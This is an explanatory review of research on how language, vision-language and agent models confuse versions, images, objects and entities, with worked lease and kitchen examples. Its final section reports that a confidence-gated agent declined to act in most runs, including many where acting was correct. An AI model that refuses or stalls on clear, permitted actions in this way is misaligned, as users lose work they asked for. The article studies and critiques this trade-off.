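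Asking models to locate the answer didn't help either. They could correctly say that it was at the end of the stream, but were no more accurate afterwards. Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts in three out of four comparisons, and some ran out of room for their reasoning at around 100 updates. By contrast, Opus 4.6's MRCR score apparently depended on a large reasoning budget. Finding and counting eight riddles takes much less writing than reviewing thousands of updates, which may explain the difference.

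### Is the first value easier to recall than the latest?

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared proactive and retroactive interference directly. They tested 39 models on streams in which each of 46 categories took between 3 and 300 values in turn. After the same kind of stream, they asked the model for either the first or the latest value of each category.

Average accuracy in recalling the first value was 96.0% with 50 values per category, 72.9% with 100 and 24.6% with 300. For the latest value, average accuracy fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. Therefore, in every model, earlier material disrupted recall of later material more than the reverse.

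To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj reduced each accuracy curve to a single score:

score = ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

A(N) is the accuracy in per cent with N values per category. The logarithm stops the longest streams from dominating the result, and a perfect model would score about 188. On average, models scored 69.5 points higher on first values than on latest values. The gap varied between models with a standard deviation of about 40 points, and dividing 69.5 by that gives the reported effect size of d = 1.73. The effect is large and consistent, but d doesn't measure the share of answers that were wrong.

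The gap between scores for first and latest values varied widely by model. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3, so a model can do nearly as well on latest values as on first ones.

Some individual figures look unreliable. Llama-3.2-3b recalled first values 0% of the time with three values per category and 76% with 300, which probably reflects the format of its answers more than its memory. GPT-5 and o1 have the same overall score for first values, even though GPT-5's accuracy fell to 38% at 300 values and o1's stayed at 100%. GPT-5 should have scored noticeably lower under the formula. The direction of the effect was the same in all 39 models, so it is safer to rely on than their ranking.

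Chattaraj and Raj also found that model size predicted recall of first values but not of latest ones. Wang and Sun, however, had found that larger models resisted proactive interference better. Wang and Sun's evidence is probably stronger on this point, because their analysis of size used only open models, whose sizes are public. Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they list GPT-5 nano with the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

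### What the wrong answers contained

Chattaraj and Raj sorted about 15,000 errors from 54 models, including 15 that had not completed every test:

| Kind of error | When asked for the first value | When asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the input | 0.9% | 0.2% |
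| Nearly the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Models almost never attached a value to the wrong category, but they lost track of which value was current. In the lease example, a model with this problem would answer "90 days" because that was once the notice period for lease A, but it would rarely take a figure from lease B.

The low rate of invented values in Chattaraj and Raj seems to conflict with Wang and Sun, who saw invented values increase at high loads. Chattaraj and Raj combined errors from all loads, which could hide such an increase. The two papers also disagree about which old values models return. Wang and Sun found values from just before the latest one when there were few updates, while Chattaraj and Raj found mostly early values in the shortest streams. The first pattern is consistent with models tracking order imprecisely, and the second with models favoring the start of the input.

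Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97% of wrong retrievals carried no sign of doubt. They used a language model to look for explicit refusals and found them in 8.6% of the cases where a model gave no latest value, and in none of the cases where a model gave no first value. That is roughly 350 refusals among all 15,000 errors, or a little over 2%, which is consistent with the 97% figure.

That figure therefore includes thousands of cases in which the model left the value out. A user can see that an answer is missing, but an outdated value is more dangerous because it looks like a proper answer. Outdated values made up just over half of the total errors.

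### How far does the comparison with people go?

Both papers draw on experiments with people. Wang and Sun cite evidence that as outdated items accumulate, people get worse at recalling the latest one at first and then level off, while the models they tested kept getting worse. Wang and Sun suggest that people discard an old link before they store a new one, and that models have no equivalent step. People can also at least partly forget something when told to.

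In the human experiments closest to Chattaraj and Raj's, new learning usually disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning, but the models they tested showed the reverse. Like Salvatore and colleagues, Chattaraj and Raj suspect that one-way reading is responsible, but they didn't look inside the models to check. Extra practice with the earlier material can reverse the human result.

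People in a memory experiment have to remember the list, while a model still has the whole list in its context when it answers. A person who could reread the list would easily find the last entry for "visual art". The model's failures look more like errors in searching a page than like forgetting, although the comparison with memory helps predict which wrong entry the model will return.

These experiments are also far harder than most conversations, because they can change a value 300 times. A tenant's notice period might change twice, giving three values, and with three values per category the models averaged about 94%. The newest models on Chattaraj and Raj's list are from 2025, before the large gains on MRCR.

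### Models that hold to an early guess

A model can also introduce a wrong version itself. People rarely give every detail in their first message, and a model that answers anyway has to guess the rest. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Models did worse than when they got everything at once, partly because they guessed too early and kept relying on those guesses when later messages contradicted them.

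Suppose a tenant with two leases asks, "How much notice do I have to give?" and the model answers "90 days" from lease B. The question was ambiguous, and the model could have asked which flat the tenant meant. The tenant then mentions leaving the Mill Street flat on 30 June. This settles that the question is about lease A, which requires 30 days. If the model now tells the tenant to give notice by 1 April, it is still using lease B despite the new information.

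Interference may be part of the reason. The model's first reply is now in its context and directly answers the tenant's question, while the right clause may be pages away in legal language. An experimenter could test this by changing "90 days" in that reply to "75 days" and leaving lease B unchanged. If the deadline moves by 15 days, the model is using its earlier answer, and if it doesn't, the model is probably still reading the wrong lease.

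The opposite mistake also happens. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a steering message, which a user sends to redirect work in progress, as a completely new goal and lost track of the original request. If a user asks for a letter of no more than 200 words to their landlord, then adds, "Mention the broken boiler," the model might write 500 words about the boiler. OpenAI says Astra is better at this, but gives no figures.

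Multi-IF, a test that Laitz and colleagues used in Portuguese, comes closer to measuring it. The user makes a request, adds a rule about format, and then adds another change, and the final answer has to satisfy all three. GPT-5.2 scored 87.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 88.0% at high reasoning effort. The scores average three turns, including the first, when there is nothing earlier to forget. A model can also remember a rule but fail to follow it, so the remaining 12 or 13% isn't a rate of forgotten instructions.

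### "It", "the first one" and who said what

In ordinary conversation, people rarely identify a text as precisely as MRCR does. They write "it" or "the first one" and expect the other person to know what they mean.

"The first one" can depend on which list the user has in mind. A tenant might upload lease B before lease A but discuss lease A first. If the model then summarises both leases in order of rent, with lease B at the top, "the first one" could mean lease B because of the upload or the summary, or lease A because of the discussion. Models in Chattaraj and Raj's test recalled first values very well with up to 50 values per category, but "first" had only one possible meaning in that test.

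What "it" refers to often depends more on meaning than on which thing was mentioned most recently. A tenant might write, "The Mill Street lease arrived today, with someone else's lease stapled to it. Can I end it early?" The tenant almost certainly means the Mill Street lease, although the other lease was mentioned last. A model that gave too much weight to recent words would choose the wrong one. MRCR can't detect this mistake because its final request contains no pronoun to interpret.

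Models can also confuse who said what. In a pasted email chain, the landlord might propose 90 days' notice and the tenant might reply with 30. If the tenant asks what the landlord proposed and the model answers "30 days", it has made what *VoxMem* calls a binding error. This error is especially easy to make with emails because people quote each other, so the tenant's message may contain the landlord's words in full.

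In a chat with one user, hidden markers show the model where each turn begins and ends. Wang and Sun's results suggest that models rely heavily on these markers. A plain sentence saying that one stream of updates had ended and another was starting made little difference. Wang and Sun then inserted a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user introduced a new set of updates. After that, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate with 150 updates per key as it had been with 30 to 45.

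The model never gave the answers attributed to it in that exchange. A model usually has no record of what it said apart from the text in its context, so it can't easily tell a genuine earlier reply from an inserted one. A pasted email chain lacks even the markers that separated the speakers in that exchange, so the model has to match each statement to a name in a header that may be several paragraphs away.

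## Why do models mix up images?

Suppose a tenant uploads photos of the kitchens in two flats and asks what colour the tiles are in the first. If the first kitchen has white tiles and the second has blue, a model might answer "blue", which is a wrong-source answer, or "blue and white", which is a blend. Models make both mistakes with text too, but a photo usually has no heading or name to show which flat the tiles are in.

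A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, first turns each image into tokens. An image encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. A connector then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) points out that no component in the common open designs is designed specifically to match a colour to its object. The language model has to do that with attention, much as it connects Ann to pie.

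The model receives two photos as two stretches of one sequence of tokens, usually followed by the question. Tokens from the second photo can take in information from the first, and tokens in the question can take in information from both. Details from the two photos could therefore get mixed up in either place.

Developers put special marker tokens at the start and end of each image to keep the images apart. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that removing or replacing these markers lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Each image's tokens attend strongly to that image's own marker, so they all pick up the same extra signal. This signal works like a tag for "image 3" and resembles the binding IDs in text.

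The tags are not enough to separate the images completely. When the researchers amplified the tags in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, the third image's attention to the first two fell by about half. The model's accuracy on MuirBench, a test of 12 multi-image skills, rose from 37.3% to 42.4%. The same change barely affected InternVL3-8B's accuracy, which went from 36.88% to 36.92%.

### Tulips and roses

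Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) named this mixing "cross-image information leakage" in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*. For each of 500 pairs of images, they wrote one caption describing the target image, one describing the other image, and one merging the two. The model had to choose the target's caption when given either the target alone or both images.

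In their main example, the target image shows yellow tulips. Given only that image, the model chose the caption "yellow tulips". When a picture of red roses was added, it chose "yellow tulips and red roses". In another example, the second picture showed blue irises, and the model chose the caption with tulips and irises. When the researchers replaced the irises with sunflowers, it chose the one with tulips and sunflowers. This is the same test as editing lease B, but with pictures, and it shows that the extra flowers came from the other image.

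Across the 500 pairs, the results differed by model:

- Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption when it had only the target. With both images, the probabilities of all three captions centred near one third, so the model could hardly tell them apart.
- Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the merged caption more often when it had both images.
- Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the three, chose the merged caption less often with both images, but its accuracy still fell from 85.3% to 76.7%.

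The last result deserves more discussion than it gets in the paper's appendix. There were only three captions, so if the newer model chose the correct and merged captions less often, it must have chosen the other image's caption more often. It seems to have made fewer blends and more wrong-source errors.

These choices don't prove that the contents of the images had mixed inside the model. "Yellow tulips and red roses" is a true description of the two pictures together, so a model that represented them separately but failed to identify which one the request was about might choose it. A model that correctly described the wrong picture would choose the other image's caption.

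Park and colleagues also looked for mixing in the models' activations. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average similarity between the activations of different images rose from 0.340 when the model processed them separately to 0.366 when it processed them together. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarity barely changed (0.336 and 0.335), even though that model chose more merged captions. The measure may be too coarse to detect what goes wrong.

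### How FOCUS works

Park and colleagues designed a method called FOCUS that reduces leakage without retraining the model. For N images, it works like this:

1. Keep the first image clear and add random noise to all the others. Run the model and record its score for every possible next token.
2. Repeat this with each of the other images as the clear one, always leaving the images in their original order.
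3. Run the model once more with noise on every image. This gives the scores the model produces when it can see little or nothing.
4. Subtract a fraction of the noise-only scores from each of the other sets, and add up the results.

In symbols:

final score = Σ (scoreᵢ − α · score_noise), for i = 1 to N

Here scoreᵢ comes from the run in which image i is clear, and α sets how much of the noise-only score to subtract.

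Suppose the question is which flowers are in the first image, and α is 0.5. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Possible answer | First image clear | Second image clear | Noise only | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulips | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| roses | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| orange | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Tulips" wins because it scores very high in the run where the first image is visible. In the other run, the roses are visible, but their score rises only a little because they are in the second image and the question is about the first. "Orange" comes from the noise and would have tied with "roses" without the subtraction.

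The noise doesn't always hide the other images. FOCUS mixes each of them with noise in a proportion that the researchers tuned for each model and test, and in some set-ups the noise made up only 10 to 30% of the mixture. For three of the six main models on one benchmark, tuning also produced a negative α, which means that FOCUS added the noise-only scores instead of subtracting them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the noise-only run cancels out unwanted side effects.

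### How much does it help?

In the clearest test, the model sees two images and one of their two captions, and must choose the image that the caption fits. It then does the same with the other caption. The image score counts only the cases where both choices are right. Guessing independently each time would give 25%, and always choosing the first image would give zero.

The table shows image scores in per cent before and after FOCUS. VisMin uses pairs of images with one small difference. Its easy set changes an object or an attribute, and its hard set changes a spatial relation or a count. In Winoground, the two captions contain the same words in a different order.

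| Model | VisMin, easy | VisMin, hard | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 30.0 → 74.3 | 6.8 → 26.8 | 6.3 → 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 53.3 → 61.4 | 39.8 → 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.7 → 92.1 | 49.6 → 58.3 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 → 93.5 | 56.7 → 59.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | – | 54.8 → 70.5 |

InternVL3-2B has the largest gains, but two of them only bring it to about chance. A score of 6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been choosing the same position for both captions most of the time. FOCUS may mainly have stopped it from doing that. On the easy set, 74.3% is well above chance, so the model did tell those images apart.

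Qwen3-VL-8B gained just 0.26 points on the easy set, where it had little room to improve. FOCUS can still help newer or larger models, as Qwen3-VL-32B gained almost 16 points on Winoground.

The gains were much smaller on broader tests. Mantis-Eval includes questions about comparing sizes and weights, and MIRB covers perception, knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, FOCUS raised average accuracy by 1.1 points on Mantis-Eval, 0.4 on MuirBench and 1.1 on MIRB. These benchmarks don't sort wrong answers by cause, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors were mix-ups.

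Differences in set-up can also change scores by more than these gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.9% on MuirBench in Park and colleagues' experiments and 45.2% in Lee and colleagues' tests of image markers. Park's team shrank the images to save memory, which may explain part of the gap.

The evidence for the individual steps of FOCUS is weak. On a small set of Mantis-Eval questions, accuracy was 76.2% with the full method, 71.4% without the noise on the other images, and 61.9% without the noise-only run. Those percentages correspond to 16, 15 and 13 right answers out of 21. On the larger test set, leaving out the noise-only run lowered accuracy by less than a point.

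### Why not handle each image separately?

All six models that Park and colleagues tested on MIRB became less accurate when shown one image at a time, even though this should help if other images cause the trouble. Each model answered separately for each image, then used those answers, labelled with the images' order, to produce a final one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 38.2%.

Many questions about several images ask for a comparison. If a tenant sends photos of a ceiling before and after a leak and asks what changed, the model might describe each photo as "a white ceiling with a lamp". Both descriptions are true but omit the faint stain, because neither photo alone shows that the stain matters. FOCUS keeps every image in its original position, so the model can still use their order, but the noise limits how well it can compare fine details.

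FOCUS needs an extra run for each image. With 16 images, an answer took 14.3 seconds instead of 2.5, even with all the runs in one batch. Its results were mixed on tasks where the main difficulty was finding one relevant image in a long input.

### Does it help to say which image?

If models mix up images because they don't know which one a request is about, adding "look at image 3" to the request should solve most of the problem.

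In *Back to the Question* (2026), Huynh, Cohen and colleagues tested this with 9,052 multiple-choice questions. Each question needed only one image, and they added up to five others. For most of the questions, they first screened out any added image that could support an answer by itself. The average accuracy of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 points with five.

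Some models could identify the right image and still answer wrongly. On questions about the sizes of simple shapes, Qwen2.5-VL picked out the relevant image 99.4% of the time when five others were present. But the share of these questions it answered correctly in every ordering of the answer options fell from 70.7% to 36.4%. LLaVA-OneVision instead had trouble identifying the relevant image, picking it out only 29.8% of the time.

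Averaged over all the tests, five extra images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 13.1 points. Naming the right image in the prompt recovered 2.3 of those points. Having the model choose an image first recovered about a quarter of the loss, counting only the cases where it chose correctly. Removing the other images after a correct choice recovered all of the loss.

The model first has to work out which image the request is about, and then has to answer from that image without interference from the others. These steps are easy to confuse, but a clear request helps only with the first. Because the screening removed most rival answers, the model was probably not just answering the question about a different picture, as it would be if it confused two leases.

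Extra images also make the input longer, and Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) concluded in *More Images, More Problems?* that length was the main problem. When they asked older open models to count objects across sets of images, accuracy fell as the sets grew from 2 images to 35. Compressing the image tokens to between a quarter and an eighth of their number improved accuracy, but blurring the images without shortening the input didn't. The gain therefore came from the shorter input.

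Huynh and colleagues tested length differently, by replacing the extra images with black rectangles that took up the same number of tokens. Scores fell 3.2 points with five black images and 13.3 points with five real ones, so about three quarters of the loss came from what the images contained. The two findings are partly consistent, because length accounted for more of the loss on Das and colleagues' own counting questions than on the other tests.

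### Where the pictures get into the answer

Huynh and colleagues then investigated how the extra images affected Qwen2.5-VL's answers. The last token, from which the model predicts its answer, gave over 90% of its attention to text. The question's tokens attended to the images more, but with five extra images present, only 23 to 39% of their attention to images went to the relevant one.

The researchers blocked different connections in the model's middle layers to see which ones mattered. Preventing text tokens from using information from the extra images corrected 47% of the errors those images had caused, but made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Preventing image tokens from using information from earlier tokens, including those from other images, corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong.

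In this model, much of the interference therefore seems to happen in the question. As the model processes "What colour are the tiles?", the word "tiles" picks up information from both kitchens, and the answer draws on that mixture. This may be why stronger markers between images help so little. They reduce mixing between the photos, but information from all the photos can still reach the words of the question.

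The blocking experiment covered only one model, and its second version was imprecise because it also cut images off from any earlier text. It is still stronger evidence than a map of attention, because blocking a connection changed the answers.

### Binding within one image

A single photo can cause similar errors. If it shows a blue square and a red circle, a model may report a blue circle. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction when it happens to people. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) use a long-standing account of human vision to explain the similarity. When people must take in a scene very quickly, they process its colours and shapes in parallel and sometimes join them wrongly. They can avoid this by attending to one object at a time.

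Models partly use an object's location to keep its features together. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of coloured shapes in a grid, with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the one left out. Its activations encoded that shape's location first, and its colour and form only in later layers. The model seemed to use the location to retrieve the other features.

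To check this, the researchers asked the model for the colour of one of four shapes and swapped its internal signals for two locations. When they did this in the layers where the model retrieves features, the model gave the other shape's colour in 93 to 99% of cases. Feng and Steinhardt ran a similar test with people and capitals, but here the label is a location in the picture.

The location signals were weaker when the shapes shared features. With nine shapes that all differed in colour and form, the model found the missing one 99% of the time. When the nine shapes were combinations of three colours and three forms, accuracy fell to 89%. With 16 shapes, it fell from 79% to 59%. Replacing the weak location signal with an average one from the more varied images closed about half of each gap, so poor location signals caused some of the errors but probably not all.

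Haputhanthri and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model searched for a green T, for example, its attention went mostly to objects that were either green or T-shaped. After they trained the model to give the coordinates of each object in turn before answering, its attention moved from the look-alikes to the target. It could also count more objects than it had seen in training, while the accuracy of a version that answered directly dropped to zero on the larger counts.

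Most of the information loss probably happens after the image encoder. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much an encoder's output reveals about which colours go with which shapes in pictures of 18 shapes each. The tokens for the patches held about 92% of this information, while the single token that summarises the whole image held less than half. Vision-language models generally receive the patch tokens, so the language model gets most of what it needs. But a researcher's decoder can extract information that the model never uses.

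### Taking a colour from the object next door

Coloured shapes on a plain background are very different from ordinary photos. For *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images, mostly real photos, that each contain a row of three to six similar things, such as cars, cups or people. Their 9,580 questions include "What color is the leftmost car?" and "Is the middle car red?" They counted a wrong answer as misbound if it matched another object in the same row.

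| Model | Accuracy | Misbound answers | Misbound share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 75% |

Gemini and Qwen3-VL-Plus were almost equally accurate, but a much larger share of Qwen's wrong answers matched another object. The accuracy scores don't reflect how much that difference matters to someone using a model to find their own bag in a row of bags. An agent working from a screenshot could click the wrong button for the same reason.

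Xu and colleagues stress that about 80% of the misbound answers came from an object right next to the target. Picking another object at random would already land on a neighbour about 60% of the time across the test, because most rows had only three objects. In a row of three, the middle object is next to both others, and each end object is next to one of the two. The excess over 60% is still notable, and it resembles the neighbouring-group answers in the clause experiments. But a quarter of the questions asked about an object to the left or right of another one, and misreading that relation could also produce a neighbour's colour.

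A further test suggests that the measured misbinding rates for the strongest models are too high. Xu and colleagues cropped the photos closely around the target and asked for its colour again, which is like removing lease B. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate on these questions fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, so the other objects had caused many of its errors. Gemini's rate rose from 7.2% to 9.0%, even though the other objects were mostly cropped out. Some of the answers counted as misbinding may be misjudged colours, such as navy taken for black, that happen to match another object.

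Some tests of binding have the opposite problem, because a model can pass them without binding anything. Chodavarapu gave six models 500 questions about how two things in a photo were related, such as whether the man was wearing the pants or the pants were wearing the man. The models still got between 66% and 95% right when the photo was replaced with a plain grey image. Chodavarapu also found no link between mistakes on such questions and a tendency to report objects that weren't there, across 200 images.

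### What about frontier models?

In 2026, the commercial models Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus still had some trouble with phrases like "the third car from the left" within a photo. There is less evidence about phrases like "the third photo", which refer to a whole image. Huynh and colleagues ran the most direct test of naming an image, but they used only small open models.

*CrossView* (2026) tested models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on questions about scenes filmed by several cameras. On two of its collections, models counted objects correctly only 25 to 47% of the time. They identified the best camera for a view 20 to 35% of the time, but scored 40 to 55% on questions about the order of events in the same videos.

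These scores are low, but they don't measure how often models confuse one camera with another. Counting people across four cameras requires the model to connect the images, unlike the example of the two kitchens, where it has to keep them apart. It must recognise that the person on camera 1 is also on camera 3, and a model that kept the cameras separate would count that person twice. GPT-5.2 is also an older model now, and the large gains on MRCR since its release show how quickly a result on long text can go out of date.

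### One cause or two?

Errors within an image and errors between images look alike, and similar fixes help with both. Pointing to objects one at a time reduces errors within an image, and removing the other images eliminates errors between images in at least one model. But isolating the relevant object or image would help against almost any kind of interference, so this is weak evidence for a shared cause.

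Huang and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a model looked at a grid of patterns and had to say what was in one cell. It reported "a triangle with an X inside", which combined the contents of two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much less common when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images. Boundaries between images therefore seem to prevent some mix-ups that lines within an image don't. Cutting up the grid may also have reduced errors by giving the model a more detailed view of each cell.

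If confusion between images, objects and documents had the same cause, a fix for one should also help with the others. Lee and colleagues also tested their stronger markers on text, by having the model summarise several news articles, but the gains were tiny. On one collection, Qwen2.5-3B's score for word overlap with a reference summary rose from 27.30 to 27.52.

Both kinds of error probably happen partly because attention goes to things that resemble the target. They may differ in whether the label for location or the label for the image fails. Location separates objects within one photo, but with two photos the model also needs a reliable label for the image, because both photos have a top left corner.

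This would be easy to test with two photos that each show four mugs, arranged in the same square, where all eight mugs have different colours. The experimenter asks for the colour of the top left mug in the second photo. If the model picks a wrong mug at random, it will choose the top left one in the first photo about 14% of the time. A much higher share would mean that the model had the right location but the wrong image. If most errors came from the other three mugs in the second photo, the model would have the right image but the wrong location.

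## How often do agents act on the wrong object?

An agent takes a wrong-target action when it performs the right kind of action on the wrong object. For example, an agent that confuses two leases can send a notice to the wrong landlord. A chat model with the same confusion gives the tenant a wrong figure, which the tenant can still check.

### From a name to an identifier

Suppose a user writes, "Email Alex about the launch." Email software can't send anything to "Alex". It needs an address, just as a calendar needs the code of an event and a customer database needs an account number. The agent therefore works through several steps:

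1. It chooses a tool, in this case the one that sends email.
2. It looks up the contacts, threads and documents that "Alex" and "the launch" could refer to.
3. It picks one of each.
4. It writes their identifiers into a tool call, a short structured command that the software runs.

An agent can choose the right tool and still get Alex's address wrong. The search may miss the right Alex, or it may return two people named Alex and the agent may pick the wrong one. The agent may also pick the right Alex but write down the wrong address.

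Some of these breaks are easy to notice. In an example from *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent gave an email tool the names "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" instead of email addresses. The tool returned an error, and the agent looked up both contacts and sent the email again. The address of a different Sergei would not have caused an error, because it is also valid.

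The system then wrote itself a rule that if several contacts match a name, it should pick the best match, such as the person in the same city or the most recent contact, and ask the user if the choice is still unclear. The rule prevents the error message, but the most recent Sergei could still be the wrong one.

### Right tool, wrong entity

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, use "entity" for any person, document, event, account or other object that an agent can act on. They describe an action by its tool t, its entity e and everything else, such as the text of the message. If t\* is the right tool and e\* is the entity the user meant, then

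entity binding failure = [t = t\* and e ≠ e\*]

As in the formula for the clause experiments, the bracket is 1 when its statement is true. An agent that cancels a meeting instead of moving it has used the wrong tool, whereas moving the wrong meeting is an entity binding failure.

Many requests involve more than one entity, and the action fails if the agent misidentifies any of them. "Send Alex the latest launch document" fails if the agent sends the right Alex the wrong document. An agent that picks each entity correctly 95% of the time would get both right about 90% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

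Opening the wrong document usually does less harm than deleting it, so Babu and Indukuri also define a weighted version:

risk-weighted failure = r(t) × [t = t\* and e ≠ e\*]

The weight r(t) depends on the tool. The paper rates reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending, sharing and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. With invented weights of 1 for reading and 5 for deleting, an agent that opens one wrong file and deletes another in ten runs scores (1 + 5)/10, or 0.6. If it instead deletes two wrong files, it scores 1.0. The plain error rate is 20% in both cases.

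### Sixty office tasks

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Each task came with a small simulated office system that listed the candidate objects with details such as names, owners and dates. They ran five models with six methods on each task, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

Four of the methods were baselines that had to act. The direct method gave the model the request and the tools. A semantic filter first removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request, and a causal filter removed tools that the current situation didn't call for. Entity retrieval added a list of candidate entities. The other two methods could ask the user instead of acting.

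| Method | Right action | Wrong entity | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Semantic filter | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Causal filter | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Entity retrieval | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with causal filter and recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

The baselines acted on the wrong entity about a quarter of the time, but no run used the wrong tool. A test that checked only the choice of tool would therefore have given every method a perfect score.

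The filters could hardly help, because they narrow down the tools and the models were already choosing the right one. Adding a list of candidates didn't change the overall rate either, so the models apparently had trouble choosing between candidates.

The risk weights don't change the comparison between the baselines, because each baseline's weighted score is about 4.3 times its plain error rate. The weighted scores range from 1.037 to 1.123.

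### Where the errors came from

The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Direct | Semantic filter | Causal filter | Entity retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right entity depends on time or date | 100% | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |
| No unique target | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared names | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same name in several systems | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
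| Document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicates, clear requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages fit the overall totals only if eight tasks depended on time, five had no unique target, and 13 involved shared names or several systems. In that case, 40 of the direct method's 78 wrong actions came from the time tasks, 25 from the tasks with no unique target, and 13 from the tasks with shared names or several systems. The first two groups contain 13 of the 60 tasks but produced five sixths of the errors, while 34 tasks produced none.

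The 25 errors on tasks with no unique target follow from the rules of the test. When a request is to delete the old launch plan and there are several, the agent should ask which one. But the baselines had to act, and Babu and Indukuri counted any action as wrong. These runs show what happens when a developer forbids an agent to ask, and they reveal little about how well it tells entities apart. Without them, the direct method acted on the wrong entity in 53 of 275 runs, or 19%.

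Forty of those 53 errors came from the eight time tasks, which all five models failed. Typically, a model moved an internal "launch sync" meeting instead of the launch event the user meant. Random picks would have been right occasionally, so something consistently drew the models to the wrong event. The tasks may contain a strongly misleading cue, they may be close copies of each other, or the answer key may be debatable. The tasks are public, so other researchers can check.

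Leaving out the time tasks as well lowers the rate to 13 in 235, or 5.5%. The 26% therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind Babu and Indukuri chose to write. They describe their figures as failure rates under constructed conditions, not estimates of how often agents fail in real use.

Surprisingly, models made no errors on document versions, even though they often returned outdated values in the long streams of updates. Those streams had up to hundreds of unlabelled values per category, while each document here was a separate item with its own title and date. Models may handle a few labelled versions well, or these tasks may have been easy.

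The age of the models is also unclear. Babu and Indukuri list Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet", but give no version numbers for the two Claude models.

### How the action gate works

The two safer methods put a check between choosing a tool and running it. For "Email Alex about the launch", the gate works like this:

1. It looks up which entities the tool needs. Sending an email requires a recipient, while a thread and attachments are optional.
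2. It lists every plausible candidate for each phrase, such as everyone called Alex in the contacts and recent threads. The list should be generous, because the gate can't choose or ask about someone who isn't on it.
3. It gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request.
4. It records the evidence for the best candidate, such as an email address, a job title or a recent thread.
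5. It runs the tool only if the best candidate scores high enough and is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Otherwise, it asks the user.

The last step has two conditions:

s(best) > τ and s(best) − s(runner-up) > δ

Suppose the minimum score τ is 0.8 and the minimum lead δ is 0.2. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar scores 0.30, the agent sends the email to Chen. If Kumar instead scores 0.85, both are good matches and Chen leads by only 0.05, so the agent asks whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. If Chen scores 0.60 and Kumar 0.10, the lead is large but the match is weak, perhaps because the user means an Alex who isn't in the contacts, so the agent should ask here too.

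The experiment prompted the model to compare the candidates and act only if one had enough support. No separate program computed these scores, so the results can't show which values of τ and δ would work well, or whether a model's scores would be reliable enough to use.

### What the gate cost

Neither gated method acted on a wrong entity in any of its 300 runs. But the confidence gate declined to act in 205 of its runs. The task had no unique target in 25 of those and one correct target in the other 180.

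The direct method chose the right entity in 222 runs and the confidence gate did so in 95. The gate prevented 78 wrong actions, but it also declined in at least 127 runs where the direct method was right. The version with the causal filter and recorded evidence prevented at least 144 right actions.

Babu and Indukuri report a 0.0% rate of unnecessary questions for both gated methods. The rate counts only questions about requests in the "clear" group. A question about which version of a document to edit did not count as unnecessary, even though the baselines picked the right version every time.

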